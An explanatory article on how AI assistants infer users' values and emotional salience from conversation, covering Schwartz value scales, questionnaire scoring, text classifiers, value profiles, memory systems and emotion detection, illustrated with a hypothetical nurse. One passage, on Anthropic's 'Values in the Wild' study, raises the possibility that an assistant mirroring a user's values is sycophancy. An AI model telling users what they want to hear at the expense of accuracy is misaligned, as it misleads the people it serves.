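# How AI assistants infer a user's values and emotional salience from conversation

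## What does an assistant infer when it infers values and emotional salience?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to converse by training on very large amounts of text. Many assistants now keep notes on the people who use them. Over weeks of ordinary requests (fix this letter, plan this trip, what do I tell my boss), an assistant can form an impression of what a person wants, what they value and what affects them emotionally. It will have to infer much of this, because the person never stated it. Psychologists and computer scientists study how to make such inferences from text and how far to trust them.

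The question has become practical because assistants now act for their users. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, adds that subscribers in the United States approve purchases through a ChatGPT Wallet and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Meta's rival agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*), and CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada signed up within a month and a half. OpenAI promises in *Bringing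 dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. An agent that does this needs some idea of what matters to its user, and it will sometimes act on that idea when the user is not watching.

### Preference, value, affect and salience

A hypothetical nurse asks an assistant to help her apply for a hospital job in Toronto, far from home. Over three weeks she sends drafts and questions, and complains at length about her flatmate, who leaves dishes in the sink and plays music while she tries to sleep after a night shift. She mentions her mother once, in this message: "Put Toronto first, I can't take another month of his dishes, and my mum's ill but anyway, what do I write under 'motivation'?"

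A preference is a ranking of one option above another, often tied to a situation. The nurse states one when she puts Toronto ahead of her other applications. Affect is what a person feels, including brief emotions and longer moods. Her obvious irritation about the dishes is affect. Emotional salience is how much a topic matters to a person emotionally, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. How much she writes about a topic can be a misleading sign of its salience. Dozens of her messages are about her flatmate and only three words are about her mother, yet most people who read that "but anyway" would guess that her mother matters more to her.

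A value is a lasting goal or standard that guides a person's choices across many situations, and the nurse doesn't name one in her message. She may want Toronto because she wants independence, but professional ambition, a plan to send money home, or just a wish to get out of the flat would explain it equally well. Knowing her values, and not only her preference for Toronto, would help predict choices she has not yet faced. For example, if Toronto fell through and a senior post opened at her current hospital, an ambitious nurse would probably take it, while a nurse who wanted to run her own life somewhere new might not.

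*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) also separates values and preferences from beliefs, which are what a person takes to be true. The nurse may prefer Toronto because she believes it pays better. If she learns that it doesn't, her preference could change even though her values haven't.

### The Schwartz values and how a questionnaire scores them

To say which values a person holds, researchers need a list to choose from. The one that predominates in research on values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who began in 1992 with ten. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same ground more finely into 19. In the version that Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested, the values fall into four broad groups, with three values on the borders between groups:

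| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought (freedom to develop one's own ideas); self-direction in action (freedom to decide what one does); stimulation (novelty, excitement) |
| *Border* | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power over people; power through resources |
| *Border* | Face (protecting one's public image) |
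| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people) |
| *Border* | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence as caring and as dependability (both toward one's own circle); universalism as concern for all people, as care for nature and as tolerance |

The groups form a circle, so self-transcendence also borders openness to change. Values are closer together in the circle when a person can pursue them in the same act. Defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity, so the first two are neighbours and conformity lies opposite them. For the same reason, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare the arrangement to a colour circle, where each shade blends into the next and people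 can divide the circle into as many slices as they need. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them.

Because values are arranged in a circle, evidence about one is also evidence about others. For example, Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reports that religiosity goes most strongly with tradition and least with hedonism, and that the relation usually weakens step by step around the circle in both directions between them. So if the nurse's move really is about self-direction, an assistant has a weak reason to guess that tradition ranks lower for her. The reason is weak because the pattern holds across populations, and many individuals prize both values.

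Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the 19 values with 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value. Most people complete it in four to eight minutes. Each portrait describes someone by what is important to them. For example, a conformity item reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), so they don't have to name their values or even think of themselves as having any. Schwartz and colleagues say explicitly that they infer respondents' values from the portraits they see as similar to themselves. The usual standard for checking an assistant's inferences is therefore also inferred, though far more carefully.

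Scoring takes two steps. The first is to average the three ratings for each value. The second, called centring, is to subtract the person's own average over all the items:

$$c_v = x_v - \bar{x}$$

Here $x_v$ is the raw score for value $v$, and $\bar{x}$ is the person's overall average. Suppose the nurse rates the three achievement portraits 5, 4 and 5, a raw score of 4.67, and her overall average is 4.5. Her centred score is +0.17, so achievement is a mid-ranking priority for her. A colleague who gives the same three answers but averages 3.5 overall gets +1.17, so achievement is a leading value for that colleague. Schwartz argues for centring because people use rating scales differently, with some agreeing with nearly everything, and because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and therefore on their relative importance.

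Centring also discards a person's average rating across all values. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) point out that a person who rates every value low and a person who rates every value high can end up with the same centred profile, although the second may be much more guided by values in general. Centring can also change findings considerably. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality (on a scale from -1 to 1) is -0.57 with centred scores and -0.25 with raw ones. Relative importance seems the right measure for an assistant deciding which of two considerations to put first, but the discarded average might be more useful for deciding whether to bring up values at all.

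Schwartz and Cieciuch gave the PVQ, a values questionnaire, to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found that people's priorities are rather alike. Among the group averages, the median centred score was +0.79 for caring and -1.40 for power over people. An assistant that guessed that a user cares about those close to her and does not want to order people about would therefore often be right before reading a single message. The questionnaire also measures some values less reliably than others. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers are, rising toward 1 as the three items for a value agree. For 15 of the 19 values, alpha passed a modest threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups, but it averaged 0.58 for personal security and only 0.47 for humility. When an assistant and the questionnaire disagree about a person's humility, the questionnaire may be wrong.

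### What a feeling is evidence of

Psychologists often describe affect by its valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and its arousal, which is how intense or activating it is. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model places feelings on these two axes. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low, anger is unpleasant and high, and gloom is unpleasant and low. Valence and arousal describe a momentary state, whereas emotional salience belongs to a topic and can persist while the person feels little. They also leave out what a feeling is about, and they barely separate anger from fear, which sit close together on Russell's axes. A nurse who is angry about her flatmate needs very different help from one who is afraid of him.

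Appraisal theories hold that an emotion arises from a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. Richard Lazarus, in *Emotion and Adaptation* (1991), divided this evaluation into two parts. In primary appraisal, the person judges whether something they care about is at stake and whether the event helps or harms it. Secondary appraisal covers who deserves blame or credit and whether the person can cope. Different judgments produce different emotions, such as anger at an offence against oneself or one's own, or sadness at a loss that nobody can undo. Klaus Scherer's component process model divides appraisal into a rapid series of checks for relevance, consequences, ability to cope, and fit with the person's own standards and those of society. In both theories, an event that doesn't affect anything the person cares about produces little or no emotion.

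The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are themselves judgments of value. To grieve is to judge that something outside one's control, now lost, was of great importance to one's own life. On her view, a person's feelings are practically a record of what they value. Schwartz and Cieciuch make the more limited claim that one defining feature of values is that they elicit emotion when activated. Yun and colleagues build on that link, reasoning that because people tell chatbots what they did and how they felt about it, chat logs should show what they value.

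An assistant that infers a value from an emotion is reasoning from effect to cause. Activated values produce emotion, but so do noise, hunger and four night shifts in a row. How much an outburst should count as evidence of a value depends on how much more often people who hold that value have such outbursts than people who do not. For dishes in the sink, the difference is probably small because nearly everyone minds them.

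Better statistics would not resolve a deeper doubt about inferring values from feelings, because a person can disown a strong feeling. The nurse might envy a colleague who wins a promotion, think the envy petty, and want no part of it in how she lives. She would then have a second-order preference, a preference about her own preferences, against what her envy points to. Philosophers have raised a related objection to Nussbaum with the case of a passenger who sincerely judges that the plane is safe but is terrified anyway. A person can also hold a deep value for years without feeling much about it. A scrupulously honest person may hand back a lost wallet and feel nothing in particular, because nothing has threatened their honesty.

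Emotion is decent evidence that something matters to a person, but much weaker evidence of which value is involved. It cannot by itself show whether the person endorses the feeling.

### From inner state to stored profile

Five steps separate what the nurse feels from what an agent does for her, starting with expression. She may complain about the flatmate partly because he is safe to complain about, and drop the subject of her mother because it isn't safe. The agent may be unable to tell a topic she avoids from one she has no feelings about.

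Then she has to express herself in text. Her voice might catch on the telephone, but when she types, the only sign of feeling left is "but anyway". What she types also depends on why she is using the assistant. Her draft application letters for Toronto are full of ambition and professional pride because such letters demand them, and an assistant that took the drafts at face value would mistake a convention of the genre for a passion for achievement.

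At the third step the model reads the text, and even human readers disagree about which values a text expresses. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate which Schwartz values 5,211 social media posts express. One post said that not every disability is visible. All its raters saw concern for equality in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed widely about humility. Agreement was low across the whole set, and an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with people even less than they agreed with one another. The raters were judging isolated posts by strangers, and an assistant with three weeks of context has more evidence. But the assistant also has a harder task, because it has to infer which values the user holds, and a message can express a value that its writer does not hold.

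The assistant then stores its interpretation in a profile. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory learns a user's preferences, projects and constraints so that later conversations don't have to start from scratch. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains that it now writes a summary the user can read and update. OpenAI lists staleness and correctness among the problems it built the new system to tackle. A line such as "main source of stress: flatmate" could stay in the profile after the nurse and her flatmate no longer live together, and without the messages behind it, even she may find it hard to say why it is wrong.

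The last step is use, where a small error can change sign. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, steer a model's advice with centred PVQ scores. For each value they multiply the user's score $u_v$ by the value's relevance to the question, $r_v$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

The two values with the highest products of relevance and score guide the answer, and the prompt tells the model to give less weight to up to two relevant values on which the user scores below their own average. The profiles come from a questionnaire that people filled in. Suppose an assistant instead guessed the nurse's profile from chat, with +0.8 for achievement, +0.5 for self-direction in action and, because her mother came up only once, -0.3 for caring. She asks whether to accept a start date in March. Caring and self-direction are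 fully relevant (1) and achievement is partly relevant (0.5), so the products are -0.3 for caring, +0.5 for self-direction and +0.4 for achievement. The advice then favors independence and career, and the prompt tells the model to give less weight to her care for her family.

In a chat she would see that advice and could object to it. An agent that works between conversations gives her fewer chances to do so. OpenAI suggests using a Dot to watch for apartments that suit the user's budget and preferences, and an agent that ranked the flatmate as her chief concern might well start with that search. Having to approve purchases would let her stop a deposit on a flat she does not want, but it would not alert her to a cheap flight home that the agent never looked for.

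## How can values and preferences be extracted from what a person says?

For most people, an agent has to learn about its user from text they wrote for some other purpose. Researchers have tried five main ways of inferring values. The simplest is to label each message with values from a fixed list. A model can also fill in a values questionnaire as it predicts the user would, describe the user in ordinary language, or name values without a list. Where a service records what people click, watch or buy, models can look for values in those records too. Each method produces a rather different description of the nurse.

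### Labelling text against a fixed list

The oldest programs measure how much of a person's text comes from word lists that a researcher has drawn up, one for each value. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, produced the most comprehensive set of lists, with over 1,000 entries. Its scores correlated only weakly with people's questionnaire answers about the same values, from 0.10 to 0.16 on Facebook updates and from 0.12 to 0.31 on essays in which people described their values outright.

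Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, applied the dictionary to short life stories and found average correlations of 0.07 and 0.12 in two groups. Achievement also appeared more important in the stories than in the writers' own answers, probably because people often choose to tell episodes in which they had to succeed at something. The nurse's application letters would exaggerate achievement even more, and a word count would pick up little more than "mum" from her remark about her mother.

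Word lists also ignore context. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, give the examples of "party", which has several meanings, and of "freedom of" and "freedom to", which can convey different values. Researchers therefore turned to classifiers, models that learn to assign labels from examples that people have already labelled. A series of contests called ValueEval gave them a common test. According to Kiesel (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*, 39 teams entered the 2023 contest, which asked which of 20 values lay behind each argument in a collection of more than 9,000. The contest scored them with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of correct labels that the program finds):

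$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best F1 score was 0.87 for concern for nature but only 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face and humility. Unlike nature, humility mostly lacks a vocabulary of its own.

The 2024 contest used harder material. Scharfbillig and colleagues had 66 experts on values mark up 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The experts also marked whether a text presents each value as attained or constrained. That distinction would help an assistant, because people often reveal a value by complaining that something is in its way. The nurse's "I can't take another month of his dishes" may well express either independence or an orderly home as a constrained value, without praising either.

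*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports that the best 2024 entries on the English translation averaged an F1 of 0.28 across the 19 values, and that the best on the original languages reached 0.39. About half of the sentences express no value, so there are many in which a program can wrongly detect one. The experts who labeled the sentences agreed only moderately before a second group reviewed their labels.

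Current language models need no training examples. A developer can give the model a list of values and a message and ask which values apply. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on 1,000 short Russian texts, using Schwartz's original ten values. The models' first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among their top three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right 86% of the time on its first choice. These figures are far higher than the contest scores, but the task was much easier because every text had one main value and the set included only texts whose value two other models had already agreed on.

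The models' mistakes ran in one direction. They read 30% of the texts about universalism (concern for everyone) as benevolence (concern for one's own circle), but made the opposite mistake only 3% of the time. They also tended to read tradition as conformity. Across the whole set, the errors overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. More messages would not correct this kind of error. If the nurse argued that agency staff deserve the same shifts as everyone else, a model could easily record this as kindness to her colleagues.

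Yeste and Rosso (2026) found in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* that assigning a sentence to a broad group from the circle of values, then choosing a value within that group, does not reliably improve detection. If the first step picks the wrong group, the second cannot pick the right value. In the same tests, prompted models of up to 10 billion parameters did worse than classifiers trained for the job. Those models are far smaller than the ones behind today's assistants, so the result mostly concerns what a developer can do on a small budget.

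Larger models are good at predicting what readers in general will see in a text. When Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on the 600 social media posts on which raters agreed most, its average correlation with individual raters rose from 0.17 to 0.29, above the 0.20 correlation between two people. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar result on 4,503 posts from the same collection. The model's typical error against the consensus was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for a human annotator.

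But a consensus of readers is an unreliable guide to what the nurse values. Epstein and colleagues found that for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly readers held a value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. A model trained to match readers' judgments may therefore also learn their projections.

### From labels to a profile

A program has to count labels to turn them into a profile, and counting adds errors. A classifier gives each value a probability, and a threshold decides when that probability is high enough for a label. Yeste and Rosso compared the classifier's label counts with those of experts on 14,569 sentences. With the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier assigned 39% fewer labels than the experts, and with the threshold that gave the best contest score, it assigned 28% more. When they set the thresholds so that the classifier assigned each value as often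 as experts had in a separate sample, the total was within 1% of the experts' total.

Even then, differences between people can shrink. Let $\pi$ be the true share of a person's messages that express a value, $t$ the share of those messages that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of the remaining messages that it labels by mistake. The classifier then reports

$$\hat{\pi} = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

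and if it errs at the same rates for two people, the difference it reports between them is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (t - f)\,\Delta$$

Using Yeste and Rosso's figures, suppose that 14% of the nurse's messages and 6% of a colleague's express achievement, and that the classifier has $t = 0.50$ and $f = 0.05$. It will label 11.3% of the nurse's messages and 7.7% of the colleague's as expressing achievement, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.6 and the two users look more alike than they are.

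Dividing by $t - f$ restores the gap, but only if the classifier has the same error rates for both people. In Yeste and Rosso's data, the error rates differed between groups of texts, and corrections of this kind inflated some differences as much as 3.9-fold. How plainly something is written varies at least as much between people as between groups of texts. A classifier would probably miss more of what matters to someone who says "but anyway" than to someone who speaks directly.

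### Filling in a questionnaire as the user would

Instead of labelling messages, a model can read the whole conversation and then answer the Portrait Values Questionnaire as it predicts the user would. The developer puts the portraits to the model one at a time, and the model rates each on the usual scale of 1 to 6. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, the developer can use the average it expects and not only its single most likely rating. For a value $v$ with three portraits, the score is

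$$x_v = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{k=1}^{6} k \cdot p(k \mid \text{portrait } i, \text{conversation})$$

Centring then works the same way as it does for a human respondent. The method produces 19 numbers that a researcher can compare with the user's own answers, which makes it easy to test. Yun and colleagues tested inferences about values on people who had chatted with a bot for a month.

One portrait describes a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. For weeks the nurse has complained to the assistant about her flatmate but, as far as the assistant can tell, has never complained to him. A model might reasonably divide its probability equally between ratings of 4 and 5, for an expected rating of 4.5. It would not have reached this inference by counting words.

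She has never mentioned protecting nature, but the model still has to score the portrait about it. Its score will probably be close to the one it would predict for young nurses in general. In the finished profile, that guess looks just like the score based on three weeks of complaints. A developer could let the model decline to answer, or make it cite the messages behind each rating, but the profile would then have gaps.

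Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire's consistency, also becomes less useful. A model that answers all three portraits for a value from one general impression of the nurse could easily give more consistent answers than she would and still be wrong about her.

### Writing a value profile in plain language

A profile can also be a paragraph of text. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) introduce a way to measure how much information about a person such a paragraph contains. Their data are ratings rather than conversations. Thousands of people judged whether comments were toxic or hateful, answered opinion polls, or made moral judgments. The method treats the profile as the middle of an autoencoder, a system that compresses information and then tests how much of it is preserved.

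Sorensen and colleagues first split each person's ratings at random into a part for fitting and a part for evaluation. An encoder, which is a language model with a prompt, reads the ratings in the fitting part and writes a short description of the values that would explain them. A decoder, which is another language model, reads only that description and a new item, and gives a probability for each answer the person might choose. Training adjusts the decoder to make the person's real answers as probable as possible:

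$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid D_i^{\text{fit}})}\left[-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_i^{\text{eval}}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, v)\right]$$

Here $D_i^{\text{fit}}$ and $D_i^{\text{eval}}$ are the two parts of person $i$'s ratings, $q_\phi$ is the encoder, $v$ is the profile it produces, and $p_\theta$ is the decoder's probability for answer $y$ to item $x$. The quantity in brackets is the decoder's loss, which is large when the decoder gives the person's real answers low probability. Sorensen and colleagues leave the encoder untrained, partly so that its descriptions stay readable. If they trained both models together, the encoder could start producing profiles that help the decoder predict answers but that people can't understand.

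To compare profiles with other kinds of information, they train one decoder that knows nothing about the person and another that receives a representation $R$, such as a profile, demographic details or the raw ratings. The usable information in $R$ is the drop in average loss on people whom the decoder did not see in training:

$$I(R) = H(\text{no information}) - H(R)$$

Suppose the nurse must choose between two cover letters. A decoder with no information about her assigns her choice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. Given the profile "wants to run her own life and plays down family worries", the probability rises to 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.36. Given the full record of her earlier choices instead, the probability is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. The profile reduces the loss by 0.34 and the record reduces it by 0.47, so the profile preserves about 72% of the record's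 usable information.

Sorensen and colleagues found that on their four large datasets, the best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in the raw ratings. Demographic details added little, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation predicted a great deal. Raw ratings predict best, but a one-paragraph profile keeps most of that information, and the user can read and dispute it.

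One limit on what the study implies for an assistant is that much of the information was not very specific to each person. When the researchers gave each person the better fitting of just two profiles, they preserved 60% of the usable information on the toxicity data and 51% on the opinion survey. With eight profiles to choose from, the predictions were about as good as with one profile per person. The moral judgments could not be grouped this way as easily. A profile may therefore work by matching the nurse to a group of similar people, which is helpful but less informative than knowing her individual values.

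The other is that ratings are unusually clean evidence, because a rater answers a definite question and isn't also trying to get a letter written. An encoder that reads the nurse's chats has to identify what counts as a choice. The closest she comes to giving ratings is probably when she accepts, rejects or rewrites a draft, and a developer could test the profile on what she does with later drafts. The typical danger of this method is that a well-written profile can seem insightful whether or not it predicts anything.

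### Letting values emerge without a list

The fixed lists come from research on people's lives in general, but people ask assistants for much narrower things. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, let a model name whatever values it found. They began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a model to remove those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. They then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give short labels to the values in each conversation. To protect privacy, they removed labels that occurred in only one or a few conversations.

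The study produced two separate collections of values. One has 3,307 values that Claude showed in its replies, including values that were only implicit in its recommendations. The other has 2,483 values that users expressed, and for these the model recorded only what people stated outright. If a user planning a family reunion says they want to strengthen family bonds, the model records "family bonds", but if they are also considering a cheap campsite, it infers nothing from that. Most of the paper concerns Claude's values, and the very common ones, such as helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), are about doing a job well.

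The most common user value was authenticity, at 3.8%, followed by efficiency and clarity. Authenticity appeared most often when people were writing marketing copy, fiction and career materials, where it may be a standard for the text rather than a deep commitment. If the nurse asks for a letter that sounds authentic, the method could record authenticity as her value, although she was only describing the letter she wanted. It would probably record nothing about her mother, because she never says that her mother matters to her. This caution about inference protects the nurse's privacy, but it misses what is perhaps the most important thing in the conversation.

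Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. Deciding whether a user has expressed any values seems harder. The extraction found user values in 45.1% of conversations, while a separate prompt, which classified how Claude responded to users' values, found them in 64.3%.

Huang and colleagues also measured mirroring, which they define as the same value appearing on both sides of a conversation. When the user expressed a value, Claude mirrored the user in 20.1% of cases where it was supportive, 15.3% where it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted. They leave open whether mirroring is proper responsiveness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests). Their method does not record who brought up a value first.

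That gap can lead to errors in a user's profile. Claude is especially likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" when people ask for advice about relationships. Suppose it does so about the flatmate, and the nurse agrees that boundaries are important. A program that reads the exchange later could record healthy boundaries as one of her values when she was only being agreeable. A profile builder should at least note which side introduced each value and give less weight to those the user merely accepted.

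### Mining values from behaviour

Recommendation systems have long predicted what people will click on next, usually from records of their recent interests. In *Multi-agents based User Values Mining for Recommendation*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the same records to infer people's values, which are more stable than their interests. In their example, a person who cares about benevolence clicks on a story about a violent crime. A system that accounted for that value would not keep recommending similar stories.

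The ZOOM method takes a log of the news articles someone has read or the films they have rated. A model first summarises every item so that more of the log fits into the prompt. Two "evaluator" models then propose which of Schwartz's ten values the person holds. One reads the log in order and the other reads it shuffled, because a person's lasting values should not depend on the order of the items. Each evaluator produces four candidate answers. Two "supervisor" models each choose the best answer from one evaluator and then debate for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, a final supervisor decides.

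Chen and colleagues compared the results with labels from human annotators for 50 users in each of two datasets. ZOOM reached an F1 of 0.68 on news and 0.73 on films, whereas a single model reached 0.12 on both. Without the debate, ZOOM's scores fell to 0.27 and 0.36. However, the comparison favors ZOOM because the models were small and could process only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so without summaries only two or three items from a user's history fit. A current model could process the entire log, and ZOOM's advantage might be much smaller.

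A greater problem is that nobody asked the users what they valued. The annotators guessed from the same kind of record, so agreement with them shows only that ZOOM infers the values a person would infer from a log. Chen and colleagues offer indirect support. When they added the inferred values to a recommendation system, its top ten included the user's next choice 4% to 5% more often in three of four tests, and 40% more often in the fourth. The inferred values were useful, then, but any good summary of a person's tastes might have helped as much. The framework also treats a profile that contains both self-direction and tradition as a mistake, on the grounds that they conflict, although many people hold both.

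A log of the nurse's activity could show what matters to her even when her messages don't mention it. If she has looked up flights home four times this month without telling the assistant, those searches are better evidence of how much her mother matters to her than anything she has typed to it. But logs also reflect what a service chose to show her. If an agent sends her flat listings every morning, her log will soon show that she reads a lot of them, partly because the agent keeps sending them.

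### Comparable scores or a description that fits

A fixed list of values lets researchers compare people. With centred scores for the 19 values, they can also check the inference against the nurse's own answers, see whether her scores have changed since last month, and use evidence about one value to adjust the estimates for its neighbours in the circle. A description such as "wants to leave without seeming to abandon her mother" allows none of this, but it is probably a better guide to helping the nurse with the Toronto letter than a score of +0.5 for self-direction in action.

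Open descriptions can also produce overlapping labels. The ten most common user values in Huang and colleagues' data include "clarity", "clear communication" and "directness", and it is hard to tell whether two users with different labels from this group value different things. The researchers sorted 3,307 values expressed by Claude into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, which in effect created a new fixed list. They think all of Schwartz's values have some equivalent in this list, but it also includes values missing from his. Few established frameworks include standards such as logical coherence, which come up constantly when people work with an assistant.

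Sorensen and colleagues' decoder may offer some of both. A researcher can compare two descriptions that share no words, because the decoder can turn each into predictions about the same set of choices. If the predictions are the same, the descriptions differ only in style. The approach works only as well as the decoder does, and someone has to decide which choices to include. Still, it seems the most promising approach for an assistant, which needs a description that suits one user and a way to tell when that description is wrong.

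### Storing a profile and revising it

An assistant can keep the messages and build a new profile from them whenever it needs one, or keep only the profile and edit it as new messages arrive. Sorensen and colleagues' comparison of raw examples with profiles suggests that keeping the messages preserves more information. It also lets a better model correct an older model's misreadings, but it requires storing everything the nurse has typed about her flatmate. A short profile takes less computation to use and is easier for her to inspect, but the assistant can't recover anything the first summary left out.

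Memory systems that edit stored facts during conversations differ in how they handle contradictions. Mem0, a memory layer for AI agents, has a model compare each new fact with similar stored ones and then add it, update an old entry, delete one or do nothing. Zep, a rival system, keeps a contradicted fact but records when it stopped being true. Either approach works for an address, but the dated history is better for a preference because it distinguishes a person who has changed her mind twice from one who never has.

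An assistant should treat values differently, because a single message should seldom overturn a lasting goal. Suppose that in the fourth week the nurse writes that she may turn Toronto down because it is too far from her mother. Her preference has changed, so the assistant should drop the entry "Toronto first", but her values may be the same. More likely, the profile was wrong to rank caring low, and this message is the first evidence of the mistake. She may also have just had a bad phone call and feel differently on Thursday.

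Bayes' rule shows how far one message should move the estimate. Let $C$ stand for the claim that caring is among her leading values, and $m$ for the message:

$$\frac{P(C \mid m)}{P(\text{not } C \mid m)} = \frac{P(m \mid C)}{P(m \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

If the assistant had put the chance of $C$ at 40%, the odds were 2 to 3. If such a message is six times as likely from someone for whom $C$ is true, the new odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. That is a large change, but the bad phone call could still explain the message. If she repeats the decision the next day, the odds should barely change, because the second message mostly reports the same event. A system that counts every mention as new evidence would become certain far too quickly, as it would have with the dishes.

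The stored profile can also distort how a model reads new messages. A model that sees "ambitious" in the nurse's profile may interpret her doubts about Toronto as holding out for a better job. One precaution is to have the model interpret the message before it sees the profile, then compare the two. A profile that a model edits message by message can also depend on which message came first, a related problem that ZOOM guards against by shuffling the log.

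The assistant should also store her corrections as evidence about her. Otherwise, if she deletes "ambitious" from the summary, the word will come back when the assistant rebuilds the summary from her old application letters. The deletion probably deserves more weight than the letters, because she was talking about herself without trying to get a job.

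## How is emotional salience detected and tracked across a conversation?

To estimate which topics are emotionally charged for the nurse, an assistant has to detect the feeling in each message, work out what the feeling is about, and combine its readings of each topic over weeks. A profile of her values would not show which topics these are. Researchers have studied how to detect feelings and find their causes extensively, but they have no standard formula for combining the readings. The choice of formula can determine whether the flatmate or the mother ranks as the more emotionally charged topic.

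### Reading the feeling in a message

Most programs either assign a message an emotion from a list or score it for valence and arousal. A widely used list comes from GoEmotions, a 2020 dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. The list separates annoyance from anger and sadness from grief. A classifier trained on this dataset would probably label "I can't take another month of his dishes" as annoyance.

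Some assistants use much shorter lists. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps people complete tasks and labels every message with one of seven states: neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited or satisfied. This list is enough to detect that a user is dissatisfied with the service, but it has no category for sadness, so the system would have to label the remark about the nurse's mother as fearful or neutral.

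Scores can record degrees of feeling, but language models seem better suited to naming emotions. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest on predicting valence and arousal from personal writing. Asking a model for numbers worked no better than asking it to name an emotion and converting the name into scores. The models also tended to give strong scores, so the team instructed them to choose the weakest score the text supported. Without a similar instruction, an assistant may overstate the salience of nearly everything a user says.

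Salience also needs a single measure of intensity. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, gave a robot a memory that calculates one from valence $v$ and arousal $a$, each between -1 and 1:

$$I = \sqrt{v^2 + a^2}$$

Quiet grief ($v = -0.8$, $a = -0.6$) and loud anger ($v = -0.8$, $a = 0.6$) both get an intensity of 1.0. This helps detect distress in someone like the nurse, who goes quiet about what hurts. But a sleepy user ($v = 0$, $a = -1$) also gets 1.0, because the formula counts any distance from the midpoint as emotional intensity.

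### Finding what the feeling is about

Emotion-cause pair extraction links each message that expresses an emotion to the messages that triggered or explain it. For a conversation with messages $u_1, \dots, u_N$, the program has to return the set

$$\{(u_e, u_c) : u_c \text{ causes the emotion in } u_e\}$$

A message can be its own cause, as when the nurse names the dishes while complaining about them.

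*Generation or Judgement?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model to list all the pairs in a conversation with asking it about one pair at a time. The second approach did better in all 18 comparisons and reached F1 scores of 57.5 to 62.1 (out of 100) on three datasets. When asked directly about true pairs, the model recognised 93% to 98% of them, so most of its omissions came from having to find every pair at once.

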